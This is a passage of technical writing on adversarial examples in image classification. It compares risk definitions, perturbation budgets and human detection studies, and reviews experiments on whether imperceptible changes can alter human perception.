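The error-region risk is also zero only if the classifier matches the oracle exactly. If the classifier's boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.5001, the risk jumps from 0 to 0.1001, because nearly every point within 0.05 of the boundary can now be moved into the small region where the classifier is wrong. If the oracle is the majority's answer, the majority has zero risk by definition, but a person who departs from it slightly may be as vulnerable as a machine. Experiments would have to determine whether people are vulnerable in this way.

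Diochnos and colleagues prove something similar for inputs made of n random bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n bits, or about 117 bits in a 10,000-bit input, can raise its error rate to at least 50% on any task. They caution that the proof doesn't cover the distributions that produce images or voices, so it doesn't directly apply to people looking at photographs.

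The choice of definition can also make a model look much more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output "yes" only if every switch on a list is on. Suppose the true rule lists 4 switches, the learned rule lists those 4 and 96 others, and each switch is on or off at random. An attacker has to flip 50 switches on average to change the learned rule's output, so the rule looks very robust if robustness is measured by prediction change. But the attacker can make the learned rule wrong by turning on whichever of the 4 shared switches are off, about two on average. The correct answer is then "yes", while the learned rule still outputs "no".

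All three definitions agree if the model is right about every original input and no permitted perturbation changes the correct label. In the one-dimensional example, this happens if no inputs fall between 0.45 and 0.55. The perfect classifier then has a risk of zero under every definition, and the one with its boundary at 0.52 has a risk of about 0.022. Clear photographs and small perturbation budgets may come close to this condition, which would explain why researchers can often use the definitions interchangeably. This condition is still an assumption about where the oracle's boundaries lie.

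Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, wanted a definition that doesn't need this assumption. Some theoretical work had concluded that no classifier can be both accurate and robust, which they found hard to square with the common view that people are both. They blamed the definition, because it penalises a model for changing its answer where the true label changes. In their version, a perturbation counts only if the model was right about x, the oracle gives x and x′ the same label, and the model is wrong about x′. The risk is

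E[ max over permitted δ with c(x+δ) = c(x) of ( ℓ(h(x+δ), c(x)) − ℓ(h(x), c(x)) ) ]

where E is the average over inputs and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The subtraction removes ordinary errors that need no attacker. In the example, the perfect classifier again scores 0. The one with its boundary at 0.52 scores 0.05, from the inputs between 0.52 and 0.57 that the attacker can push down into the strip it mislabels.

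With this definition, Suggala and colleagues prove that accuracy and robustness no longer conflict, provided that the oracle is the best possible classifier for the task. They consider this assumption reasonable because people usually supply the labels. But the proof then assumes that people are the best possible classifier, so it can't be evidence that they are. They add that if the oracle falls short of the best classifier, there is again a trade-off, now between accuracy and agreement with the oracle.

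### A panel of people as the oracle

Real annotators disagree, but Wang and colleagues assume a noise-free oracle and leave noisy ones for later work. When annotators disagree, the label depends on the rule for combining their answers. Suppose that eight out of ten people read a smudged digit as a 3 and two read it as an 8. The digit is a 3 under a simple majority, and also under the rule Tramèr and colleagues use in their experiments, which requires more than 70% agreement. Brown and colleagues require unanimity, so they would discard the image. Answering "8" is therefore a mistake under the first two rules but not under the third, which gives the image no correct label.

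Parrish and colleagues measured how often a large panel fails to settle on an answer. In a public challenge, ten participants searched a big photo collection for pictures that they expected a machine to mislabel, and submitted 10,668 distinct pairs of a picture and a label. Each pair got 19 ratings, and the 8,326 on which people disagreed with each other or with a model got 14 more. For 4,104 pairs, or 38%, no clear supermajority emerged. The share varied widely by label:

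| Label | Pairs | No clear supermajority |
|---|---|---|
| Coach | 215 | 87% |
| Bird | 2,781 | 52% |
| Chopsticks | 877 | 8% |
| Graduation | 55 | 5% |

The participants were deliberately looking for problematic pictures, so the figure for ordinary photographs would be lower. But attackers look for them too, and adversarial examples may start from pictures like these.

Adding more raters won't always resolve disagreement about a label. Parrish and colleagues trace such disagreement to how a picture depicts its subject, the raters' backgrounds and how the task is defined. Whether a drawing of a bird counts as a bird depends on the purpose of the question, so more votes can't settle it if the instructions leave that purpose unclear. In such cases there is no single c(x′), so the error-region definition has nothing to compare h(x′) with.

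Discarding the disputed pictures restores a clean oracle, but it also makes people look more accurate. If a picture stays in the set only when every judge agrees on its label, the selection rule guarantees that those judges make no errors on the set. A new person could still get some of the pictures wrong.

The oracle also changes with viewing time. Raters in the first round of the bird study worked at their own pace and took 5.6 seconds on average, about ninety times as long as the 63 milliseconds that Elsayed and colleagues gave their viewers. Diochnos and colleagues remark that the pictures in the 63-millisecond experiment are confusing enough for "I do not know" to be a plausible answer. Viewers in that experiment had only two buttons, neither of which meant "I do not know", whereas the raters who checked for birds could choose "Unable to tell". Without such an option, unsure viewers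 give labels anyway, and some of those labels will look like mistakes.

The label 0 matters most for pictures that show nothing real. If an experimenter keeps adding static to the panda photograph until nobody can make out an animal, the correct label changes at some point from "panda" to 0. That point depends on the viewers, how long they look and what the experimenter tells them to do when unsure. Beyond it, Petersen and Zech's definition counts no model output as a mistake, not even "wombat" with full confidence. An attacker who makes the panda unrecognisable to everyone has therefore produced no adversarial example for people or machines. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the attacker would have produced one for any viewer who failed to answer "panda", because the correct label is still that of the original photograph.

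## Perturbation budgets against what people can detect

The standard L∞ budgets, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, are based on the assumption that perturbations within them don't change the correct label, whether or not people can see them. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that people who are looking for a perturbation often spot one at 8/255 and nearly always miss one at 1/255, with 4/255 near the borderline. Detection rates differ widely between these tests, but much of the difference comes from how the experimenters asked the question.

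### Why one number can't be a threshold

An L∞ budget limits how far each colour value may move, but people are poor at judging the absolute brightness of a point. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, compares this to dipping a finger in water, which doesn't reveal the temperature in degrees. Human vision mostly registers differences between neighbouring areas, or contrast. For a pattern of light and dark stripes, the usual measure is

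contrast = (L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min)

where L_max and L_min are the amounts of light coming from the bright and dark stripes. Suppose an attacker takes a plain mid-grey area with the value 128 and turns it into stripes of 136 and 120, using the full 8/255. The light from a typical screen rises with roughly the 2.2 power of the pixel value, so these stripes have a contrast of about 14%. On a light grey of 230, the same eight levels in each direction give a contrast of only about 8%.

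Whether people can see a striped pattern of a given contrast depends on the width of its stripes. Vision scientists describe this width by spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle (a degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length). People are most sensitive at a few cycles per degree, where in good conditions they can see contrasts below 1%. Sensitivity falls steeply for finer patterns, and above 50 or 60 cycles per degree even people with good eyesight see only uniform grey. Stripes that alternate between one level above and one level below mid-grey have a contrast of about 1.7%, so even a 1/255 perturbation could be visible if it formed broad stripes on a blank background.

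Viewing distance and resolution affect how visible a perturbation is, because people's sensitivity to a pattern depends on how many cycles it has per degree of visual angle. On a monitor with pixels a quarter of a millimetre wide, seen from 60 cm, about 42 pixels fit into one degree. The finest possible pattern, in which neighbouring columns alternate, then has 21 cycles per degree. From twice as far away it has 42, close to the limit of what people can see. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture tenfold, so that each original pixel becomes a ten-by-ten block, reduces the same pattern to 2.1 cycles per degree at 60 cm, which is near peak sensitivity. People do enlarge these pictures, which are only 8 mm wide on that monitor at their original size. The norm of the perturbation, computed on the original pixels, is the same in all three cases.

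A picture's own texture makes it harder to see an added pattern of similar scale and orientation, an effect known as masking. Noise of eight levels can be invisible in gravel or feathers but obvious in a clear sky. Borji suggests that a small perturbation would be easier to notice on a sketch, which has no background texture to hide it. An L∞ budget permits the same change in the sky as in the gravel. It also permits the same change in each colour channel, although green contributes about ten times as much as blue to brightness on a standard screen.

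### Norms, resolution and a shift of one pixel

Another drawback of L2 is that its size depends on the picture's resolution, so we can judge little about visibility from an L2 figure unless we also know the resolution. An L∞ budget of ε permits an L2 size of at most ε·√n, where n is the number of colour values. At ε = 8/255, this maximum is about 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 12.2 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels (n = 150,528). The larger picture has 49 times as many values, so its maximum is seven times as large, though no value has moved any further. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture moves each value by about 2.3 grey levels. Spread over the larger picture, it moves each value by about a third of a level, which an ordinary 8-bit file can't store.

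An L∞ budget doesn't grow with the number of pixels, but its visual effect still depends on resolution. If two pictures appear at the same physical size and one has seven times as many pixels per side, its pixels are a seventh as wide and its finest patterns have seven times the spatial frequency. At the same budget of 8/255, pixel-by-pixel noise will usually be harder to see in the higher-resolution picture.

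A change that people can't see can also have a large norm. Borji gives slight rotations and shifts as examples. In a 224 by 224 pixel picture that is black on the left and white on the right, moving the boundary one pixel to the right turns a single column from white to black, so 672 colour values change by the full range. The L∞ size is 255 levels, about 32 times the 8/255 budget. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the L2 size is √672 ≈ 25.9, more than twice the maximum the budget permits.

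Someone who sees the two versions a minute apart won't be able to tell which is which. But if the versions alternate in the same place on a screen, the edge visibly jumps. Whether people can see even this simple change depends on the task.

### Tests with birds and faces

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested how perturbation budgets relate to what people can detect. They recruited 330 people online to judge whether bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels had been perturbed. Participants first saw a clean picture beside one perturbed at 8/255, then a clean picture beside one perturbed at 1/255, as a warning that the task could be hard. They then judged 50 pictures, one at a time. These were ten photographs, each shown clean and perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

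People almost always missed perturbations of 1/255, but they spotted most of those at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks, so they treat going unnoticed as part of what makes an attack successful.

The design probably helped people detect the perturbations, because they knew what the noise looked like before they started and saw each bird five times, so they could compare versions from memory. The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own, since four-fifths of the pictures were perturbed and someone who always answered "perturbed" would have caught them all. But that person would have flagged the 1/255 and 8/255 pictures equally often. The participants flagged more pictures as the budget rose, so the increase must reflect something they saw.

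Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) chose a lower budget for faces in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*. They study perturbations that people add to their portraits before posting them, so that an image generator trained on the portraits produces poor imitations of their faces. Earlier protection methods had used budgets of up to 32/255, which Xu and colleagues consider too easy to see, and they chose 4/255 for their main experiments.

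To check this choice, they showed 26 volunteers an original and a perturbed portrait side by side and asked which one was perturbed. The volunteers could answer "first", "second" or "both images are the same". Each volunteer judged 30 pairs per budget, for a total of 780 judgements per budget.

| Budget | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35.0% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% |

Xu and colleagues describe 35% as chance performance with three options and conclude that the 4/255 perturbations are visually indistinguishable. But the two portraits always differed, so "the same" was always wrong. A volunteer who saw no difference would have scored 0% by always answering "the same" and about 50% by always picking a side.

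A score of 35% could therefore come from people who saw no difference, if 30% of the answers were "the same" and the rest were split evenly between the correct and wrong portraits. But if half the answers were "the same", 35% were the correct portrait and 15% were the wrong one, then people who chose a portrait were correct 70% of the time, which suggests they did see a difference. Xu and colleagues don't separate "the same" answers from wrong choices, so we can't tell which happened.

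We can still estimate how the volunteers would have done in a forced choice by assuming that everyone who answered "the same" would have picked a side at random and been right half the time. If all the wrong answers at 4/255 were "the same", the score would rise from 35% to 67.5%. It would rise less if some of the wrong answers came from picking the wrong side. At 8/255 the score would be between 60.8% and 80.4%, and at 16/255 between 88.3% and about 94%.

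If the detection threshold is set at 75% correct, 4/255 is below it, 16/255 is above it, and 8/255 could be on either side. By that standard, the 4/255 perturbations were imperceptible for these portraits and this task, even though 35% isn't really the chance level. Xu and colleagues also place the threshold at about 8/255. They add that larger perturbations are more pronounced and can be seen by zooming in, as one would expect given how enlargement affects spatial frequency.

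### One budget, four attacks

In another experiment, people detected a smaller share of the perturbed images, even at 16/255, twice the budget at which they caught over 80% of the perturbed birds. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, developed M-Attack-V2, an attack that makes AI systems misdescribe a picture. They showed people 50 images in random order, half clean and half perturbed by this attack, and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". People identified 42% of the perturbed images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

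Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. Ten people each looked at 40 images, ten from each attack. All 40 were perturbed, but the experimenters told participants that exactly half were and asked them to select the 20 that looked most perturbed.

| Attack | Share of its images selected |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 30% |

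The average had to be 50%, because everyone selected 20 images out of 40. If the experimenters had left out AnyAttack and still asked for half, people would have had to select more images from the other attacks. The percentages therefore rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice any one of them. M-Attack-V2 scored 42% when people judged images one by one and 32% in this test, with the same perturbation budget.

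Still, the ranking shows that a budget doesn't determine visibility. People selected AnyAttack's images nearly three times as often as M-Attack's, although no colour value in either set moved by more than 16 levels. An L∞ budget caps only the largest change, so one attack may push nearly every value to the cap in coarse blotches, while another changes most values by less or in finer patterns that are harder to see.

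### Correcting for false alarms

Yes-or-no answers mix eyesight with caution. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two by also counting false alarms, the clean pictures that people wrongly call perturbed. Its usual index of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of perturbed pictures that people flag. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who flags clean and perturbed pictures equally often has a d′ of 0. Someone who flags 84% of the perturbed pictures and 16% of the clean ones has a d′ of about 2.

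In the single-image experiment, people correctly identified 98% of the clean pictures as clean at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 93.1% at 8/255, so the false-alarm rates were 2% and 6.9%.

| Budget | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |

A d′ of 1.85 means that people could tell the two kinds of picture apart fairly well. They caught only 42% of the perturbed pictures because they were very reluctant to say "perturbed". With the same d′ and no preference for either answer, they would have caught about 82% of the perturbed pictures and wrongly flagged about 18% of the clean ones. Zhao and colleagues write that 58% of their images "pass the human check", but only about 18% would have passed if the viewers had not been so reluctant.

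The index also allows a comparison between these images and the portraits. If people judge two pictures separately and choose the one that looks more perturbed, their expected score in a forced choice is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below d′/√2. This gives about 73% for 8/255 and 90% for 16/255, which fall within the ranges estimated for the portraits, 61% to 80% and 88% to 94%. After this correction, the two experiments agree, although their raw figures at 16/255, 42% and 88.3%, seemed to contradict each other.

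Some of this agreement may be luck. The formula doesn't account for people's ability to compare two portraits point by point when they see them side by side, and the calculation uses rates averaged over people who may have differed in how cautiously they answered. When false alarms are this rare, d′ is also sensitive to small changes in their rate. At 16/255, a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 2% would lower d′ from 1.85 to about 1.55.

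Redgrave and Czajka show the false-alarm rate for the birds only in a chart. With a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 10% would give a d′ of 2.1, and one of 40% would give 1.1. A low rate is more plausible, because people rarely flagged the pictures perturbed at 1/255 and had no reason to flag clean ones more often. If so, people were better at spotting perturbations of 8/255 on the birds than on the images in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, even after the correction. The practice examples, the repeated photographs and the different attacks may explain this. Many bird photographs also have a smooth, out-of-focus background, where noise is easy to see.

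### What a budget guarantees

Some researchers have stopped calling their perturbations imperceptible. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) released 216,000 adversarial images for testing software that detects AI-generated pictures, with budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. They measured how similar each image looks to its original using LPIPS, which is 0 for identical pictures, and SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures.

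| Budget | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Eddoubi and colleagues write that a lower LPIPS supports a claim of "lower measured distortion, not of human imperceptibility", and they do not claim imperceptibility even for the 8/255 budget. They describe the two larger budgets as giving "bounded, worst-case perturbations". This wording is right, because no one had tested whether people could see the changes in these images.

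A budget of 8/255 limits the change in each colour value to eight levels. Software can check this for every image, and researchers can compare models under the same limit. Calling the perturbation imperceptible also requires a detection test, and the result applies only to the kind of picture, attack, screen and task tested. For instance, the results for the side-by-side portraits support the claim that 4/255 is imperceptible, but people spotted most perturbations of that size in the bird pictures.

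The visibility of 8/255 matters little for ordinary networks, because much smaller perturbations defeat them. Redgrave and Czajka measured the accuracy of bird classifiers at the same budgets that they used in their survey. These are the figures for one type of network, ResNet-50, choosing among 200 species:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.72% | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
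| Adversarial | 34.63% | 27.79% | 22.19% | 13.37% | 4.59% |

At 1/255, a perturbation that people almost always missed, the ordinary network got almost everything wrong.

The adversarially trained network, by contrast, lost about 7 percentage points at 1/255 and 30 at 8/255, and more than half of the total loss came from raising the budget above 2/255. Its robust accuracy of 4.59% at 8/255 measures its performance on perturbations that people in the survey usually spotted, and greatly understates its performance on those they missed. Borji suggests plotting a model's accuracy against the size of the perturbation, as vision scientists do for people. Such a curve shows how the model performs on both sides of a human detection threshold, if someone has measured the threshold on the same pictures.

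## Whether an unnoticed change can alter a person's answer

The perceptual circle depends on the premise that people who notice no change in a picture give the same answer as before. As a claim about human vision, this premise is false for at least some pictures near the border between two categories, as a thought experiment can show. Real experiments are needed to measure how large the effect of unnoticed changes is and whether it extends to clear, ordinary pictures.

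### From a cat to a dog in 100 steps

Suppose an artist turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in 100 steps, each too small for anyone to notice. People call the first picture a cat. If an unnoticed change never altered their answer, they would also call the second picture a cat, then the third, and so on up to the last. But people call the last picture a dog, so at least one unnoticed step must have changed their answer.

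The argument works because indistinguishability is not transitive. People may be unable to tell any picture in a series from the next, yet easily see that the first differs from the fiftieth.

People don't all switch from "cat" to "dog" at the same picture, and someone who sees a halfway picture twice may give two different answers. Suppose the share of "dog" answers rises from 0.02 for the first picture to 0.98 for the last, so that the average step raises it by about 0.01. Each step may have only a tiny effect, but at least one step must change the share.

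The effect of a step depends on where it falls in the series. If the share of "dog" answers follows a logistic curve, the S-shape that researchers often fit to such data, a step in the middle raises the share by almost 2 percentage points, and the first step raises it by less than 0.2. If people also fail to notice a jump of nine steps, that unnoticed jump raises the share by 17 percentage points in the middle of the series but by only 2 at the cat end.

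Such small effects are hard to measure. To reliably detect a rise from 0.49 to 0.51, an experimenter would need roughly 10,000 answers to each of the two pictures.

The crucial step might be visible, because people often find it easier to tell two pictures apart when the pictures fall on opposite sides of a category border, an effect known as categorical perception. The artist can still divide any visible step into smaller ones until nobody notices them. This would fail only if human vision made a sudden jump that stayed noticeable however finely the step was divided.

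### Pairs that no classifier can avoid

*Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) uses this kind of chain to prove a theorem about classifiers. Two inputs are indiscriminable to a person at a given time if the person cannot then come to know that they are distinct. Kamberov calls such inputs Doppelgängers, and adversarial Doppelgängers if a classifier gives them different labels. This definition doesn't require a pixel norm or a correct label.

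Kamberov's simplest example uses Weber's law, which says that people notice a difference in intensity only if it exceeds a fixed fraction of the starting value. Suppose the fraction is 2% for lamp brightness. People can't tell a brightness of 100 from 101, or 101 from 102.01, but they can tell 100 from 102.01. A series of such small steps can connect any two brightnesses. Any classifier that labels some lamps "dim" and others "bright" must therefore give different labels to two lamps that nobody can tell apart.

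More generally, two inputs belong to the same group if a chain of Doppelgängers connects them. If a classifier uses more labels than there are groups, some group contains inputs with different labels. The label must then change between two neighbors on the chain connecting those inputs, so the classifier has adversarial Doppelgängers. Kamberov calls such a classification problem "not well defined", and training cannot solve it. Telling cats from dogs is such a problem if a chain connects the two, as in the artist's series.

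The proof assumes nothing about what the classifier is made of, so it also covers a person who labels pictures by a fixed rule. But it shows only that adversarial Doppelgängers exist, and they may be rare. In a set of lamps spread evenly between 50 and 200, with the line between "dim" and "bright" at 100, only lamps between about 98 and 102 have a Doppelgänger with the other label, or 2.6% of the total. Kamberov calls this the region of conceptual ambiguity, and its size limits how often an attacker who uses only Doppelgängers can succeed.

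### How much an unnoticed change can do

If no test of any kind could tell two pictures apart, a person would give each answer as often for one as for the other, since any difference in the answers would itself tell them apart. In this strict sense, an unnoticed change cannot alter a person's answers. But people can still pick up something of a change that falls below a detection threshold of, say, 75%.

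We can work out how far their answers could shift. Suppose a person sees a picture of a cat beside an altered version and has to pick the altered one. One strategy is to pick whichever looks like a dog, and to guess if both do or neither does. If the alteration raises the share of "dog" answers by Δ, this strategy is right with probability

1/2 + Δ/2

If an alteration shifts the probability of a person's answer by 1 percentage point, using that answer to tell the altered version from the original gives a score of 50.5%, which is almost impossible to distinguish from guessing. A shift from 2% to 98% gives a score of 98%. If even the person's best strategy for telling the two versions apart scores below 75%, the alteration can't have shifted their answers by more than 50 percentage points.

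An unnoticed change cannot turn nearly every "cat" answer into "dog" as long as people can compare both versions under the same viewing conditions and use what they see. Someone who sees only the altered picture may miss the change because they have nothing to compare it with. People may also miss a change because they are looking for specks of noise and ignoring how dog-like each picture is.

### Brief glimpses

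For their experiment with brief, masked pictures, Elsayed and colleagues made the perturbations using ten networks, each with an added layer that blurs the picture towards its edges, much as the eye does. The pictures came in three pairs of classes, and each perturbation pushed the networks' answer from one class in a pair towards the other, for instance from cat to dog.

A perturbation of 32 levels could cause mistakes just by making the picture worse. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same picture. Flipping preserves the perturbation's size and texture but stops it from lining up with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, whereas the attacks succeeded on 57% to 89%, depending on the class and condition.

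Most participants were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on either the clean pictures or the controls:

| Classes | Participants | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than on controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

About two-thirds of the participants did worse on the attacked pictures than on the controls. If only the amount of noise mattered, about half should have. The average difference was clearly significant for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

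In another condition, neither button was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane with a perturbation of 40 levels that pushed networks towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three groups. Poor picture quality can't explain this, because it wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was significant among fast responses but not among slow ones.

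In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimated that people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors on attacked pictures than on controls (95% confidence interval). This is probably not an independent replication of the 2018 experiment, because the two papers share several authors and the experiments have the same design and the same number of participants in every group.

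Veerabadran and colleagues also gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. The difference remained, with these people getting 13.5% of the attacked pictures wrong and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues suspect that perturbations of this size work partly by hiding details that people need. Elsayed and colleagues had also chosen perturbations that people could notice, so neither experiment directly tests whether an unnoticed change can alter a person's answer.

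### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues came closer to a direct test in three further experiments. Each had about 390 participants and used perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Participants could look at two altered versions of the same picture for as long as they liked before choosing the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat.

In the first of these experiments, both versions showed a cat, but one perturbation raised networks' confidence that it was a cat and the other lowered it. In the second, the original showed something other than a cat. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. In the third, one version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards, say, "truck". Participants judged in separate blocks which version looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck.

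Across all perturbation sizes, people agreed with the networks more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two. In the third experiment, they agreed on 52% of trials when the perturbation was only two levels. A network that was not used to make the perturbations agreed on 85.3%.

The third experiment is the most convincing, because participants answered two different questions about the same pair. Someone who preferred the sharper or less noisy version would choose it both times, but people's choices changed with the question. The first experiment can't rule out that one perturbation sharpened the cat and the other blurred it. In the second, a separate check showed that the attacked version looked more distorted than the mirrored one, although distortion didn't explain people's choices. The third experiment's drawback is its odd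 questions. Participants might have to say which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, and they may have understood this in different ways.

Choosing the more cat-like version is also a forced-choice test of whether people can tell the two versions apart. A score of 52% is far below a 75% threshold, so the two-level perturbations were imperceptible by this test. They still influenced people's choices. People who were looking for noise might have scored higher.

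These results don't show that people saw a cat instead of an omelette. People made relatively few errors when naming single pictures, even at 16 levels. A slight push towards "cat" can decide a choice between two nearly identical pictures of an omelette because the omelette itself gives no reason to choose one over the other. It would change what people call a picture only if the picture were already close to the border between two categories.

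### Larger changes made with robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got people to name a different animal, but they used much larger perturbations. They recruited 119 people online and showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds without a masking image. Participants chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

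Gaziv and colleagues made the perturbations with an ordinary network and with adversarially trained ones. They had noticed that attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to produce changes that are meaningful to people. Most tests used L2 budgets of up to 30 on images of 224 by 224 pixels with colour values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of 30, spread evenly, changes each value by about 20 levels out of 255.

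Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, while those from a network adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3 had a very large effect. With a perturbation budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbation was designed to suggest a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Blending in part of a real picture of the target category, within the same budget, did not have this effect.

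Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste doesn't explain these results. The choice of pictures doesn't seem to explain them either, since people still chose the target 55% of the time when the photographs came from the internet and social media.

But people could probably see these changes. A budget of 30 exceeds the largest L2 norm possible under an L∞ budget of 16/255, and people usually detect perturbations of 16/255 in side-by-side tests. Gaziv and colleagues chose 30 as their limit because random noise up to that size doesn't change what people call a picture, not because people can't see the noise.

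Whether the participants made mistakes is also debatable. Gaziv and colleagues counted every answer that differed from the original category as an error. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 20 levels can sketch parts of a bird over a dog, and a person who answers "bird" may be describing the new picture correctly.

In later work, Prince and colleagues (2026) found that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neural responses than ordinary ones, according to Reznik and colleagues. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) applies a similar comparison to models of the human brain built from existing brain scans. Its main analyses use perturbations that fell below the detection threshold in a pilot experiment with people. According to the paper, nobody knows how such perturbations affect responses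 in a real human brain.

### The crocodile conjecture

The experiments so far differ in several ways from the test that Wichmann and Geirhos set for their crocodile conjecture about the photograph of bananas:

| Test | Size of change | Viewing | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32 levels | 63–71 ms, then masks | Two similar classes | 4–9 points more errors than controls |
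| Veerabadran and colleagues, pairs | 2–16 levels | Unlimited | More cat-like of two versions | 52% agreed with networks at 2 levels |
| Gaziv and colleagues | L2 of 30, about 20 levels per value | 200 ms | Nine animals | About 60% chose the target |
| Crocodile conjecture | About 2.5 levels | At least 100–200 ms, central | Banana or crocodile | Predicted: nobody fooled |

No one appears to have met the challenge. Veerabadran and colleagues used a small enough perturbation, but their participants compared two versions of an image and didn't have to say what either showed. Gaziv and colleagues got people to name a different animal, but their main result needed a perturbation with an L2 size of 30, about eight times the maximum of 3.9 allowed by the conjecture's limit of 0.01 on each value.

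Besides the similar classes and the high error rate on clean pictures, Wichmann and Geirhos object to how Elsayed and colleagues presented their pictures. Each picture was about 14 degrees wide, but the most sensitive part of the eye covers only about 2 degrees, so people saw most of the picture with their less acute peripheral vision. Wichmann and Geirhos accept that the perturbations were more than arbitrary noise to the participants, but they object that many readers took a small effect under extreme conditions as proof that people have adversarial examples.

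They also reject the idea that people are vulnerable because they can guess a machine's mistakes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate which label a machine would give to an adversarial image. A person can do that without being fooled, much as a teacher can predict a pupil's mistake. Even this ability may be limited. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that agreement between people and machines was weak, varied from image to image, and fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and of answers on offer.

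Wichmann and Geirhos justify their conjecture by arguing that people recognise objects mainly by shape, and that a tiny perturbation can't move an outline very far. This is plausible for a clear photograph of bananas, but the argument wouldn't apply to a picture whose shape already suggested two answers.

Such pictures must exist, even within the conjecture's limit on changes. If the bananas fade into a crocodile in 100 equal steps, no colour value changes by more than 0.01 of its full range in a single step. By the end, nearly everyone who used to answer "banana" answers "crocodile", so the average step must shift the answers by about one percentage point. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the pictures in the middle of the series are ambiguous, and Wichmann and Geirhos don't count ambiguous pictures as adversarial examples.

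Elsayed and colleagues' appendix includes a picture near such a border, a cat that already looks rather like a dog. A perturbation of eight levels made it more dog-like, and they say the effect of such perturbations on this picture is visible even during long viewing. This is their impression, not a measurement, because they left the picture out of their experiment.

### How far ordinary pictures lie from a border

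Everyone can accept that an unnoticed change may alter a person's answer when a picture looks almost as much like a dog as a cat. The disagreement is therefore about how close typical photographs are to the border between two answers, which can only be determined by experiment.

One could measure this in Kamberov's terms by counting the links in the shortest chain of Doppelgängers from a photograph to one that people name differently. For a clear photograph of a cat, the chain might have one link or fifty. Nobody has counted the links for ordinary photographs, but Gaziv and colleagues give a rough idea of the L2 distances involved. Two typical ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart, and a perturbation budget of 30, less than a quarter of that distance, was usually enough to make people choose the target animal. At a budget of about 9, people chose the target in roughly 10% of trials.

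These figures are upper limits on the distance, since a better attack might find a smaller perturbation that works. Gaziv and colleagues searched for perturbations using networks that only approximate human vision, and misleading people as often as a network of the same type took a perturbation about twice as large.

Reznik and colleagues show how much such an indirect search can miss. On pictures designed to make two adversarially trained networks disagree, those networks matched people's answers only 49% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. On pictures designed to make two other networks disagree, they matched 65% to 72% of the time. An experimenter who tested them only on the second set would have greatly overestimated how closely they matched human judgment.

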